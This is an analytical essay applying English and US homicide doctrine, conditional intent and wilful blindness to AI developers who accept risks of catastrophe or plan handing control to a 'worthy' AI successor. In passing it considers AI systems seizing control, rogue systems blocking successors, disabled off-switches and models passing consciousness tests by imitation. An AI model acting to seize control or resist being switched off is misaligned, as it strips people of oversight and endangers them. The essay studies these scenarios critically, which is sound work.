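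Under this instruction, jurors may find that the accused intended to kill or seriously injure even if they are not satisfied that he acted in order to do so. They may do this only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what he did, "barring some unforeseen intervention", and that he realised this.

### Four developers

Suppose that four developers build the same system, each hoping it will turn out well. They put the chance that it will kill everyone at 25%, 70%, 95% and 99% respectively. Judges have not attached percentages to any of these tests, so the table relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

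| What the accused had to foresee | Source | 25% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious risk | One judge in *Hyam* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That it was probable | Another judge in *Hyam* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That it was highly probable | A third judge in *Hyam* | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A probability "little short of overwhelming" | *Moloney* | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
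| Virtual certainty | *Nedrick* and *Woollin* | No | No | Probably not | Arguable |

In 1974 at least one of the judges who upheld Hyam's conviction would have counted even the first developer as intending everyone's death. Today the first two clearly would not count as intending it, and the third almost certainly would not, since nobody would ordinarily call something virtually certain if it fails to happen one time in twenty. The highest figure that people at leading AI companies have given is about 25%, which is far below virtual certainty.

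The fourth developer is hard to place because "virtually certain" is not just a very high percentage. *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, illustrates the rule with someone who pushes another person off a high cliff without meaning to kill him. The victim might conceivably land in a passing lorry full of hay, but the pusher could not escape a murder verdict by pointing this out, because the instruction sets aside unforeseen interventions of this kind.

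If the fourth developer's remaining 1% stands only for the thought that something might turn up, it is like the hay lorry, and he is virtually certain. But it might stand for a method of controlling AI that his own engineers are testing and that he thinks has a 1% chance of working. In that case he has foreseen the intervention and is counting on it. A surgeon who tries a desperate operation with a 1% chance of success does not intend to kill the patient. The developer can say the same of himself if he is really trying to make the method work, though the surgeon's patient was already dying and most of the people the developer endangers are not.

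He would also have a defence that does not depend on his state of mind. The instruction requires that the result was in fact virtually certain, and if a system killed many people but courts survived to try the case, few experts would testify that the deaths had been virtually certain. A developer who wrongly believed that disaster was inevitable would then escape a murder verdict, although he was as ready to go ahead as someone who believed it correctly. This part of the instruction makes little sense as a measure of blame. When the Law Commission proposed a statutory definition of intention in 2006, it required only that the defendant "thought" the result virtually certain.

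### The bomb-disposal officer

A terrorist plants a bomb in a public building and gives a warning early enough for everyone to leave. He knows that an officer will come to defuse it. The bomb goes off and kills the officer. Bomb-disposal officers usually succeed, so the terrorist may not have foreseen the officer's death as a virtual certainty. Lord Steyn accepted in *Woollin* that he might not be guilty of murder for that reason.

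Many people find this hard to accept, because the terrorist created the danger deliberately, for a bad cause, knowing that someone else would have to face it. Lord Steyn answered that the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge may impose a life sentence. He also cited Lord Lane's warning that a principle designed for terrorists would create injustices elsewhere. If foreseeing a serious risk of death were enough for murder, many dangerous drivers who killed someone would be guilty of it.

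AI safety researchers are in something like the officer's position. A developer builds a system he believes is dangerous and relies on them to make it safe before it does harm. If he thinks they have even a moderate chance of succeeding, he doesn't foresee disaster as virtually certain, so he is in the same legal position as the terrorist. It counts in the developer's favour that he wants the researchers to succeed, whereas the terrorist wants an explosion. But the developer endangers everyone, while the terrorist's warning leaves only the officer in danger.

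A developer could lose this protection if he cut the safety team until it had no realistic chance of succeeding, or released the system before the team had finished, because he could no longer say that he was relying on the team.

### Intention or only evidence of it

Lord Steyn wrote that under the model instruction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". If so, jurors who find that the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain must also find that he intended it. But under its wording, jurors are only barred from finding intention without that foresight, so they can find the foresight and still decide that there was no intention. Lord Hailsham had taken this second view in *Moloney*, where he said that foresight is evidence of intention and not the same thing as intention, though it may make the inference "irresistible".

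In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the defendants had thrown a student from a bridge into a river, where he drowned, although he had told them he could not swim. The trial judge told the jury that they must find intention if the defendants had foreseen his death as virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong, because such foresight allows a jury to find intention but does not require it. It still upheld the convictions, since on these facts a jury that found such foresight could hardly have failed to find intention.

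According to the Law Commission, the legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth object that nobody has told jurors when they may decline to find intention. Two juries could believe the same things about a defendant and return different verdicts. The Commission defended this freedom in 2006 as "the price of avoiding complexity".

This freedom would matter a great deal for the fourth developer. Suppose he is convinced that a careless rival will otherwise build a system with a 99.5% chance of killing everyone, and that his own system, which would take its place, has a 99% chance. By his own figures, he raises humanity's chance of survival from one in 200 to one in 100, which saves 40 million lives in expectation. He foresees disaster as all but certain, yet he is trying to prevent it. A jury that had to treat foresight as intention would have to find that he intended to kill everyone,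 unless he had some separate defence, whereas a jury free to consider his purpose could find that he did not. He would still have to convince the jurors that his system would displace the rival's.

If a developer's foresight is evidence of intention, so is what he does with it. In *Moloney*, Lord Hailsham recalled that Hyam had made sure that her former lover was not in the house and had taken elaborate care not to wake the people inside. An arsonist who hoped that everyone would get out would not have cared about waking them. Similarly, if a developer privately expects disaster and hides his evidence from the regulators who could stop him, it is harder to believe that he hopes everyone will be safe.

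### Whether morality has a line there

Defenders of double effect say that the tactical bomber does not intend the children's deaths, but an English jury following *Woollin* could find that he does. He would not be a murderer if the raid was lawful, since murder requires an unlawful killing. Still, lawyers sometimes use "intention" for what philosophers would call foresight. Finding that the fourth developer intended humanity's death in this legal sense would therefore not show that he resembles the aimer, because he would still be trying to avoid the outcome she is trying to bring about.

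Near-certainty changes what a developer can honestly say about himself. If he puts the chance of disaster at 70%, he can hope it won't happen and point to precautions that might prevent it. At 99%, he has little hope left by his own estimate. If no rival is forcing him to go ahead, he must either think that what he gains before the disaster is worth everyone's lives or have stopped caring about them.

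But this happens by degrees. A developer's character doesn't change when his estimate rises from 97% to 98% in any way comparable to the legal change from manslaughter to murder. The legal line has to be sharp because murder, unlike manslaughter, carries a compulsory life sentence. A moral judgment doesn't have to divide people into two groups, so blame can rise gradually with the probability.

The line also ignores how many people are in danger. Someone who throws one person off a cliff, certain that he will die, may be a murderer. The developer who takes a 25% risk imposes two billion expected deaths but is only reckless. Few people would think the developer had done less wrong if he could not justify the gamble. His fault is also more deliberate than Woollin's, because Woollin briefly lost his temper, while a developer has years to think.

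It can be innocent to act while certain that somebody will die as a result. A government that builds a motorway is virtually certain that people will die on it, and a company with hundreds of millions of users may be equally certain that its product will seriously harm some of them. They are not murderers, because they impose a small risk on each person for a benefit that most people accept. Whether the danger is justified matters more here than how certain anyone is of the harm. Being well below the *Woollin* line should therefore be little reassurance to the developer at 25%, since the line only determines which crime he might be guilty of.

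### Certain of what?

Many people who expect the worst from AI make conditional estimates, such as "If anyone builds superintelligence, we will almost certainly lose control of it." Suppose a developer puts that chance at 99% but thinks his company has only a 30% chance of building superintelligence. He then thinks his work has about a 30% chance of ending in disaster, which is far from virtual certainty.

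In an old legal example of this kind, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on his cargo. The bomb is unreliable, but if it goes off, everyone on board will die. If it does go off, it seems wrong that its unreliability should save him from a murder charge. A draft law that the Law Commission published in 1993 would have covered him, because it treated a result as intended when the person knew it would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in his main purpose. The man can succeed only if the bomb explodes, which would kill the passengers.

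On that definition, a developer whose purpose is to build superintelligence, and who is sure that it will replace humanity, intends the replacement even if he will probably fail to build it. This seems a better account of his attitude than the overall figure of 30%, because he doubts only his own competence, not what will happen if he succeeds. The case is different for an engineer who is equally pessimistic about superintelligence but works on a customer-service program, because her plan does not succeed when other people build superintelligence.

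Competition creates another gap. Suppose four companies each have an equal chance of building superintelligence first, and all four leaders believe that the first one built will certainly kill everyone. Each leader is certain that one of the four companies will cause the catastrophe but sees only a 25% chance that it will be his own, so none of them meets the *Woollin* test.

Treating the leaders as one another's accomplices would not easily close the gap. Since *R v Jogee* (2016), an accomplice must intend that the crime be committed, and foreseeing it is only evidence of that intention. Competitors who each want to get there first are not trying to help one another. A leader's position changes if his company publishes methods that all the others use, because he may then be nearly certain that he is contributing to the result whoever wins. It is no defence that the victims would have died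 anyway, since English law treats hastening a death as causing it.

A developer may also be certain that replacement will come without knowing when. Uncertainty about the date does not help someone who gives another person a slow poison. English law did not count a death as homicide if it came more than a year and a day after the act, until Parliament abolished that rule in 1996. But a long wait does matter, because it gives people more chances to intervene. Suppose the developer expects replacement in 50 years unless somebody stops it, and thinks there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will. The chance that nobody does is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so he does not believe replacement is inevitable, even if he says it is.

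### "Practically certain" in America

The threshold for knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*, awareness that a result is "practically certain", is so close to the English one that each of the four developers would probably meet both or neither. But because the American drafters made knowledge a separate grade, they did not have to stretch the word "intention". Jurors who find that the accused was aware of practical certainty must find that he acted knowingly, though he may still plead that he was justified. Tadros similarly recommends that England define intention narrowly and then list the other states of mind that are bad enough for murder.

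The Code's rules on attempt are also broader than its reputation suggests. A person attempts a crime if he acts with the purpose of causing the forbidden result or "with the belief" that his act will cause it without his doing anything more. A developer who dreaded human extinction but believed that starting a training run would bring it about could be guilty of attempted murder as soon as he started it. A developer who thought extinction 70% likely would not be covered, nor would one who believed the danger would arise only if he later chose to release the system.

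### The Law Commission's proposals

Homicide law in England and Wales may soon change. On 17 June 2026 the Law Commission published a 238-page consultation paper, which the legal journalist Rozenberg, in *Murder, she wrote*, summarised. The summary that the Commission published itself, the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences*, proposes to replace murder and manslaughter with three tiers:

| Proposed tier | State of mind | Life sentence |
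|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | Intention to kill | Compulsory |
| Second-degree murder | Intention to cause serious injury | At the judge's discretion |
| Manslaughter | Includes awareness of a risk of death or serious injury that it was unreasonable to take | At the judge's discretion |

The second tier would also include people who intended to kill but had a partial defence, such as a mental condition that reduced their responsibility. Manslaughter would cover grossly negligent killings and some deaths caused by dangerous crimes.

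If these proposals became law, the father in *Woollin* could be guilty of second-degree murder at most, since the prosecution accepted that he did not intend to kill. The proposals would also distinguish between developers whom the present law treats alike. A developer who was virtually certain that his system would seize control by force and badly injure people, but not that it would kill anyone, might be guilty of murder today if people died. Under the proposals he would be guilty of second-degree murder. First-degree murder would be reserved for developers who aimed to kill and perhaps those who were virtually certain that people would die.

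Most developers who fear AI would fall in the third tier if their systems killed people and the risk had been unreasonable. Lawyers disagree about whether reckless manslaughter is a separate category today, and the Commission wants to make it one. Its proposed wording does not require the risk to be large. The Commission reports that a substantial body of opinion regards reckless killing as among the most serious kinds, but it still ranks reckless killing below an intended serious injury that unexpectedly proves fatal. On that ranking, a man who stabs someone in the hand and unexpectedly kills him commits a graver offence than a developer who knowingly takes a 70% chance of killing everyone and then does so. The judge could correct for this in sentencing, since both offences carry a possible life sentence.

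The summary does not define intention or ask how the law should define it, even though the top two tiers depend on the word. The Commission asked for evidence on that subject in August 2025. Unless it recommends a definition, juries would presumably still use the *Woollin* instruction to decide who intended to kill, and would keep their unexplained freedom not to find intention.

The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and no outcome appears to have been announced in the week that followed. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide*, a second paper on defences and sentencing is due in summer 2027 and the final report in 2028. The government will then decide whether to act on the final report. It did not adopt the three tiers the Commission recommended in 2006.

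## Holloway v. United States: intending replacement only if AI proves worthy

Many successionists would hand the world to AI only if it proved worthy. A builder with such a plan can say that she does not intend human replacement, because she may never go through with it. In Holloway v. United States (1999), a car thief made much the same argument to the US Supreme Court.

### The gun and the car keys

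Francois Holloway and an armed accomplice picked out cars they wanted, followed them until they parked, and demanded the keys at gunpoint. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the accomplice testified that they planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun on a driver who gave him a "hard time". Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, but there was no other violence.

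Federal law punished anyone who took a car by force or intimidation "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The trial judge told the jury that an intention to harm the drivers if they refused to give up their keys was enough, and the jury convicted Holloway. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, seven to two.

Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, judged the thief's intent at the moment he demands the car. A thief who has already decided to shoot a driver who refuses has the required intent then, whatever the driver does next. Congress wanted to deter ordinary carjackings, but Holloway's reading would have limited the law to the rare thief who meant to hurt the driver even if the driver complied. Stevens also relied on a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organiser pointed a revolver at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and stopped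 work. The Illinois court found an intent to kill, although the worker obeyed. Stevens concluded that a defendant cannot cancel a forbidden intent by making the victim meet "a condition the defendant has no right to impose". The prosecution must still prove that the thief was not bluffing and would at least have tried to hurt the driver if he had needed to.

Justice Scalia dissented because he thought the majority had misused the word "intent". He argued that a man whose friend is seriously ill says he will go to the funeral if his friend dies, not "I intend to go to his funeral next week". Scalia thought that when a thief hopes for an easy theft but intends to kill if resisted, this is no more an "intent to kill" than a sea lion is a lion. He also worried that, under the majority's reasoning, someone who buys a little cocaine for himself and tells his wife that he could always resell it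 in an emergency would be guilty of possessing drugs with intent to distribute them, and that juries would have to work out what a defendant would have done in a situation that he hoped to avoid and may never have thought about.

Unlike Holloway, the builder who is waiting for a worthy AI hopes that her condition will be met. Scalia thought it tolerable to say that someone "intends" to spend Christmas in Louisiana when the trip depends on a bonus they hope for and are reasonably likely to get. By that standard, a builder who hopes that her AI will deserve to take over, and thinks it probably will, intends to hand the world to it. The majority would say so even if she thought a worthy AI unlikely, which is the only case in which Scalia's argument would help her deny that intent.

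### When a condition excuses

Some conditions do make a plan innocent. Suppose a man takes a bicycle from a rack, meaning to keep it only if it is the one somebody stole from him last month. He has a conditional purpose to keep it, but the condition ensures that he will not keep anyone else's bicycle.

Under section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law in question. Holloway planned to spare the drivers if they surrendered their cars, but, as Stevens noted, losing a car to an armed thief was exactly what Congress wanted to prevent. Hawaii adopted almost the same rule, and the official commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Conditional intent* predicts that the cases in which a condition removes the harm "will not be many".

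The rule counts a conditional purpose either as a full purpose or as none. Katyal's *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose* (1996) criticised the Code for equating a conditional purpose with an unconditional one. As a measure of blame, the equation seems crude. A robber who would shoot only if a guard fired first is less dangerous, and less callous, than one who would shoot anybody who was slow to lie down. Likewise, a builder with demanding standards for a successor has a better attitude than one who would hand over to any system. But a strict condition lessens her fault only because it makes her less likely to act on the plan, and it does not show that acting on the plan would be harmless.

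English judges also accept conditional intention. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court gave the example of armed bank robbers who hope they will not have to use their guns. A jury may properly infer that they all intended serious injury to be inflicted if they met resistance. It may make the same inference about a group of young men who confront their rivals and hope they will leave.

An accomplice who intended violence if it proved necessary can be hard to tell from one who only foresaw that it might happen. *Speculative leap in inferring conditional intent* argues that the Court of Appeal blurred this distinction in *R v BHV* (2022), when it overturned a trial judge's decision to stop a murder case against one of three co-accused. The intent of an engineer in the aimer's laboratory could be just as hard to determine. She may know that her employer would give control to a model he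 judged worthy, and stay because she likes the work. Her knowledge is evidence that she has accepted his plan, but she may be counting on the model never meeting his standard.

### What successionists are waiting for

The best-known statement of the condition comes from Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium of September 2025 and an earlier one in San Francisco that June. In a report on the San Francisco event, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it, and not people, decide the future of life. He told the reporter that the event was not about AI that serves forever as humanity's tool.

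Faggella gave his reasons in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked, if AI could carry the flame further and have experiences far better than ours, shouldn't we let it? He does not welcome every kind of replacement, and his January conversation on Robert Wright's podcast was partly about succession scenarios to avoid (Wright and Faggella, 2026).

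Others set different conditions. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella interviewed the British cosmologist under the title "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The title may be the host's summary and not Rees's words. Taken literally, it means that machines need only have experiences to replace us, and a conscious machine might be cruel. In another episode, *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's candidate for the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI. A builder who waited for that might not be waiting for human replacement, since the wiser civilisation could be ours.

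Some successionists seem to set no condition on replacement, or a very weak one. Vox reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Someone whose only condition is that the machines be more intelligent than people is very close to someone who wants replacement outright.

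### Whether worthiness removes the harm

No law forbids replacing humanity, so a court would have no statute from which to identify the harm to be prevented. Applying section 2.02(6) to the builder therefore requires deciding what would be wrong with replacement, which is what successionists and their critics disagree about.

If replacement would be wrong because something precious would disappear from the universe, then worthiness removes the harm, because a worthy AI would carry the precious thing on. Faggella's torch metaphor fits this account, and on his view the builder resembles the man who will keep a bicycle only if it is his own.

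If replacement would wrong the people who die or lose control, the successor's merits do not remove that wrong. A nephew who will kill his uncle only if the inheritance would pay for an excellent hospital still intends to kill his uncle. The law against murder protects the uncle even if the hospital would save many lives. Vox's reporter makes the underlying point that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us".

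*Why I am not a successionist* illustrates the objection with a story about chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The essay contrasts this with the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors. The llamas may be better than the chimps by any standard, but they are not the chimps' descendants, and the chimps have lost their future to them.

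Even someone who judges everything by how much value the world contains need not want AI to replace people. In a discussion of *Alignment and succession*, one reader imagined a forest whose wolves and bears never attacked people. He would have been elated if such a forest existed somewhere, but he would not have swapped every forest on Earth for it, because variety has value too. The same reply applies to Faggella's torch metaphor, since one torch can light another, and a worthy AI could spread through the galaxy while people kept the Earth. The AI's worthiness is a reason to create it, but to justify removing people or their control, its builder also has to show that people would be in its way and that its claim to the Earth is stronger than theirs.

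The conditions that a builder might set therefore do different work, depending on what happens to people.

| The builder will go ahead only if | People would die | People would live on without control |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is conscious | Harm remains | Harm remains |
| The AI is wiser and kinder than people | Harm remains | People may live better, but lose their say |
| People agree | Those who freely agreed have no complaint, though consent is generally no defence to murder | Those who freely agreed have no complaint |
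| Humanity is lost anyway | Harm largely goes, if she is right and does not hasten the end | Harm largely goes, on the same terms |

Consent removes the harm most completely because the people who would bear the loss decide whether it is one. It is also the opposite of Holloway's condition, because he would have hurt drivers who refused his demand, while a builder who truly waits for consent will stop if people refuse. If she plans to go ahead over their objections, she is in the same position as Holloway. A builder who waits only for the AI to prove worthy is in one respect in a worse position than Holloway, because a driver could save himself by handing over his keys, but people could do nothing to make a worthy AI less worthy.

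### If humanity is lost anyway

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) defend the last condition in the table. They think that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to avoid extinction. But if climate change became irreversible, or incurable viruses kept spreading, they would build robots to carry on some of what people value. The robots would copy the memories, habits and character of particular people, as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* prepares to take the place of a sick girl. Lavazza and Vilaça argue that even if the robots were not conscious, they could behave morally and advance knowledge, and might one day restart life from chemicals.

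A surgeon can plan to transplant a patient's kidneys if he dies, without intending his death, as long as she does nothing to hasten it. Someone who builds successors on Lavazza and Vilaça's terms is in a similar position, because she hopes the condition for replacement will never be met. Scalia would therefore deny that she intends replacement. If she is right that people are doomed, section 2.02(6) also protects her, because the successor takes nothing from them that they could have kept.

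Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls the proposal "a form of insurance policy" and has two main doubts about it. The money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. The proposal might also fail if AI itself were the threat, since a rogue system could stop the successors from taking over. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might defeat the rogue system. Erler answers that if people could build AI that reliable, it could presumably prevent the extinction.

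Erler also doubts that unconscious successors would be worth much. He asks how many of us would accept extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we wrote great books or played superb chess without being aware of it. If few of us would, a world of unconscious machines doing science is a poor substitute for ours. He thinks the argument for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and stronger still if the people they replaced somehow lived on in them.

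"Lost anyway" has to mean more than "probably lost". Suppose a builder puts the chance of human extinction from other causes at 90%, and releases a successor that will certainly displace everyone now. On that estimate, there is a 10% chance that the builder has destroyed people who would have survived, despite meaning only to save what could be saved.

Her estimate may also depend on what she and her rivals are doing. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy successor is worth attempting if extinction is nearly inevitable, but its author thinks the risk from AI is low. A developer who believes the AI race will almost certainly kill everyone could use the same argument to race for a worthy successor. But she would be helping to create the danger she relied on, and could not fairly cite it in her defence until she had done what she could to reduce it.

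### Who judges

Faggella's definition depends on what "you" would gladly prefer. If "you" means everyone, worthiness is close to consent, and hardly any AI will qualify soon. If it means the builder, she alone decides whether her condition is met. The organiser in the Illinois case could at least see whether the worker had taken off his overalls, but a builder who has spent ten years hoping for a worthy AI is a poor judge of whether she has made one.

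Tests might help, but they can be wrong. Suppose that one system in ten would really be worthy, and that the builder's tests pass 95% of the worthy systems and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 systems, they would pass 95 worthy ones and 90 unworthy ones, so nearly half of her handovers would go to unworthy systems. She intends to hand over only to a worthy AI, but if she knows how often her tests are wrong, she is knowingly risking a handover to an unworthy one. She has to justify that risk, as he does.

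There is no agreed test for consciousness either. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner in which examiners ask a machine, for example, whether it thinks of itself as distinct from its body and how it makes sense of reincarnation. They add that advanced language models could easily pass if their developers did not restrict them in training. A model trained on what people write about their inner lives can give the expected answers whether or not it has an inner life.

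Lavazza and Vilaça admit that, outside an emergency, the main ethical problem with building successors is who could decide to do it without universal agreement. In an emergency, they propose that a machine-learning system choose which people to copy and which traits to give the robots, because voters could hardly settle the question and experts have biases. Its makers would train it on prosocial behaviour, and people could vote beforehand to rely on it. The vote would give the choice some legitimacy, but it would not make the algorithm neutral. Somebody would still have to decide which behaviour counts as prosocial and what flourishing means, and people disagree about those things as much as about the choice of successors. Also, if the algorithm chose badly, nobody would be left to correct it.

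### Plans, open questions and wishes

Stevens described a thief who had decided to shoot if the driver refused. A thief who brought a gun without deciding what he would do is dangerous, but he does not yet have the intent. The same is true of a developer who says, "If it turns out to be wiser than us, we'll have to think about what to do." She has left the question open and is at most reckless about how she might answer it.

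A builder who hasn't decided what would make AI worthy of replacing humans can leave the question open only while she can still say no. If she lets her system become impossible to switch off before she decides, she has in effect handed over to it without applying any condition. A sincerely undecided builder therefore has as much reason as the risk-taker to want a reliable off-switch. So does a builder who has settled on a demanding condition, because she needs to be able to stop a system that fails it.

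Almost every intention has unstated limits. Alexander and Kessler (1997), in *Mens rea and inchoate crimes*, separate conditions that are part of someone's plan from circumstances that would merely make him drop it. A burglar who will take nothing if he finds no money still intends, without qualification, to steal. The law has to treat him that way, because most states let a person renounce a crime such as attempt, and he cannot renounce a purpose he never had. An AI builder might likewise plan a handover without conditions and yet abandon it if it threatened her own children. The fact that she would probably change her mind is no defence beforehand, but a condition of human consent built into her plan might be.

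Kessler, who now writes as Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, and Alexander later argued in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that intending a future wrong does not by itself make a person culpable. She becomes culpable when she releases a risk that she can no longer be sure of stopping. On this account, a successionist with a detailed handover plan and a working off-switch has not yet done the serious wrong, though she may do it the day she disables the switch. A risk-taker who disables his switch to save money releases the same risk, so at that point the account gives no special weight to her hopes, though each person's reasons for taking the risk would still matter.

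Approving of an outcome is different from having even a conditional plan to bring it about. Over drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he would be "okay with it" on the cosmic level if humans did not survive, since the AIs had learned from human writing. If he trains models because he enjoys the problem, and does nothing in order to hasten the end of humanity, he does not intend it, even if he would be content with it. His attitude may still be a reason to blame him, and it may affect how careful he is. What his company can be said to want depends partly on how many of his colleagues share that attitude.

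Faggella is harder to place because his aim is to persuade others. Tangermann's *Perchance to Dream* quotes his complaint that the people at the big laboratories know that AI is "likely to end humanity" and don't talk about it. He builds no models but urges those who do to aim at a worthy successor. Under *Jogee*, someone who encourages a crime can be a party to it even if their intention is conditional, so the condition alone would not protect him. He is protected because he is arguing in general terms for something that no law forbids, to listeners who will make up their own minds. A chief scientist who gave the same speech to her own team and then assigned the work would be planning to build a successor.

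## Jewell and Global-Tech: choosing not to find out

Recklessness, knowledge and intention all depend on what a person believed at the time. A developer who suspects his system is dangerous may therefore prefer not to investigate, so that he can later say truthfully that he did not know. Drug couriers have long tried the same defence. Judges responded with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which lets a jury treat someone who suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as if he had known it.

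### The car and the fryer

Charles Jewell drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana hidden between the boot and the back seat. He testified that he did not know about the drugs, but he did know that the car had a secret compartment, and there was evidence that he knew enough to guess what was in it. The charges required him to have acted "knowingly", but the trial judge told the jurors that they could convict if Jewell's ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". They convicted him, and in *United States v. Jewell* (1976) a majority of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the instruction. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that drug traffickers would exploit any rule that excused it.

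Four judges dissented, led by Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court. Kennedy imagined a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. The child may decide not to open it until he gets home, and he is innocent even if it contains drugs. Kennedy objected that the trial judge had not told the jurors that they could convict Jewell only if he thought it highly probable that the car contained drugs, or that they must acquit him if he really believed it did not.

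The Supreme Court took up the doctrine in 2011, in a patent dispute about deep fryers. According to the opinion in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, reproduced on FindLaw, the French company SEB held an American patent on a home fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 the American firm Sunbeam ordered fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except its looks. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

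To win, SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew the sales infringed a patent. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court said this was too little, and set two conditions for wilful blindness:

1. The person must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. He must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha met both requirements. Its head, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack patent markings. The justices could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to claim ignorance later. Kennedy, dissenting alone this time, wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy.

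### How sure, and how deliberate

Under the rival rule in section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, when a crime requires knowledge of a fact, a person knows it if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The wording does not require him to have avoided the truth. But its drafters meant it to deal with wilful blindness, and Husak and Callender concluded in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994) that it applies only to people who are wilfully ignorant.

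Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, argues that the Code's rule is both too narrow and too broad. Someone who thinks there is a 35% chance of drugs in a suitcase and refuses to open it is wilfully ignorant, but the rule excludes him because 35% is not a high probability. Someone who puts the chance at 60% and has no way of checking is merely reckless, yet the Code's wording seems to count him as knowing. On Sarch's basic definition, a person is wilfully ignorant if he has a serious enough suspicion, short of practical certainty, and deliberately fails to take reasonably available steps to settle it.

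Suppose a laboratory's model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the head of the laboratory suspects this. The table shows how each rule would classify him if he released the model without a good enough reason.

| What he believes and does | Model Penal Code, on its wording | *Global-Tech* | Sarch's basic definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, and refuses a cheap test | Knows | Wilfully blind | Wilfully ignorant |
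| 80% sure, but no test exists | Knows | Reckless | Reckless |
| 35% sure, and refuses a cheap test | Reckless | Reckless | Wilfully ignorant |
| 35% sure, but no test exists | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless |

The 35% case matters most for AI, since few developers think it highly probable that their next model is dangerous. Husak and Callender would probably side with Sarch. They imagine three tourists who each agree to carry a suitcase for a stranger who won't reveal the contents but promises that two of the three cases are empty. Each tourist can believe that his own case is probably harmless, but they think he may still be wilfully ignorant because he has good reason to be suspicious. American courts require more. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the instruction that federal judges in the western states now give juries, requires both awareness of a high probability and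 deliberate avoidance, and it excludes anyone who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

### Whether refusing to look is as bad as knowing

Courts usually justify the doctrine by claiming that the wilfully blind are as culpable as those who know. Sarch tests this claim by comparing two people who do the same thing in the same circumstances, except that one knows the incriminating fact and the other has kept himself from knowing it. In his example, the head of a car company suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again. It is hard to see why he should be treated more leniently than an executive who had read a report of the fraud.

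But Sarch does not think that choosing not to find out is always as blameworthy as knowing. Greenberg explains in *Review of Criminally Ignorant* that, on Sarch's view, someone who suspects he may be doing wrong has a duty to inform himself reasonably before he goes on. If he culpably breaches that duty, he is as much to blame as someone who knew, but he may not be if he has a justification or an excuse for staying ignorant. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, describes one of Sarch's borderline cases, in which a drug manufacturer does not investigate a danger to a few patients because the study would delay a treatment that many others need at once. Even if the manufacturer is wrong, he comes close enough to being right that he is less culpable than someone who sells the drug knowing that it will badly hurt those few.

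Other writers look at the person's reasons for staying ignorant. Luban (1999), in *Contrived Ignorance*, describes how criminal defence lawyers rarely ask their clients whether they did it. They ask what evidence the police have, and cut off a client who seems eager to confess, so that they can later deny having known. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, thinks that some lawyers and doctors are justified in staying ignorant in this way, and would condemn blindness only when the decision to stay blind is unjustified. Husak and Callender say that a person is wilfully ignorant only if he wants to keep a defence in case he is caught. According to Simons, they also think the wilfully ignorant are sometimes less culpable than those who know, and sometimes more.

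Their motive requirement suits drug couriers better than AI companies. A developer who skips a test because it would delay him by a month in a race is not preparing a defence for trial, so on their account he is not wilfully ignorant. The people he endangers have no reason to care whether he was avoiding prosecution or protecting his launch date. Sarch's duty to inform oneself covers both motives. Hellman's approach would require the developer to explain why saving a month mattered more than learning the test result, and he might have an explanation if a more dangerous rival would have used the month to get ahead.

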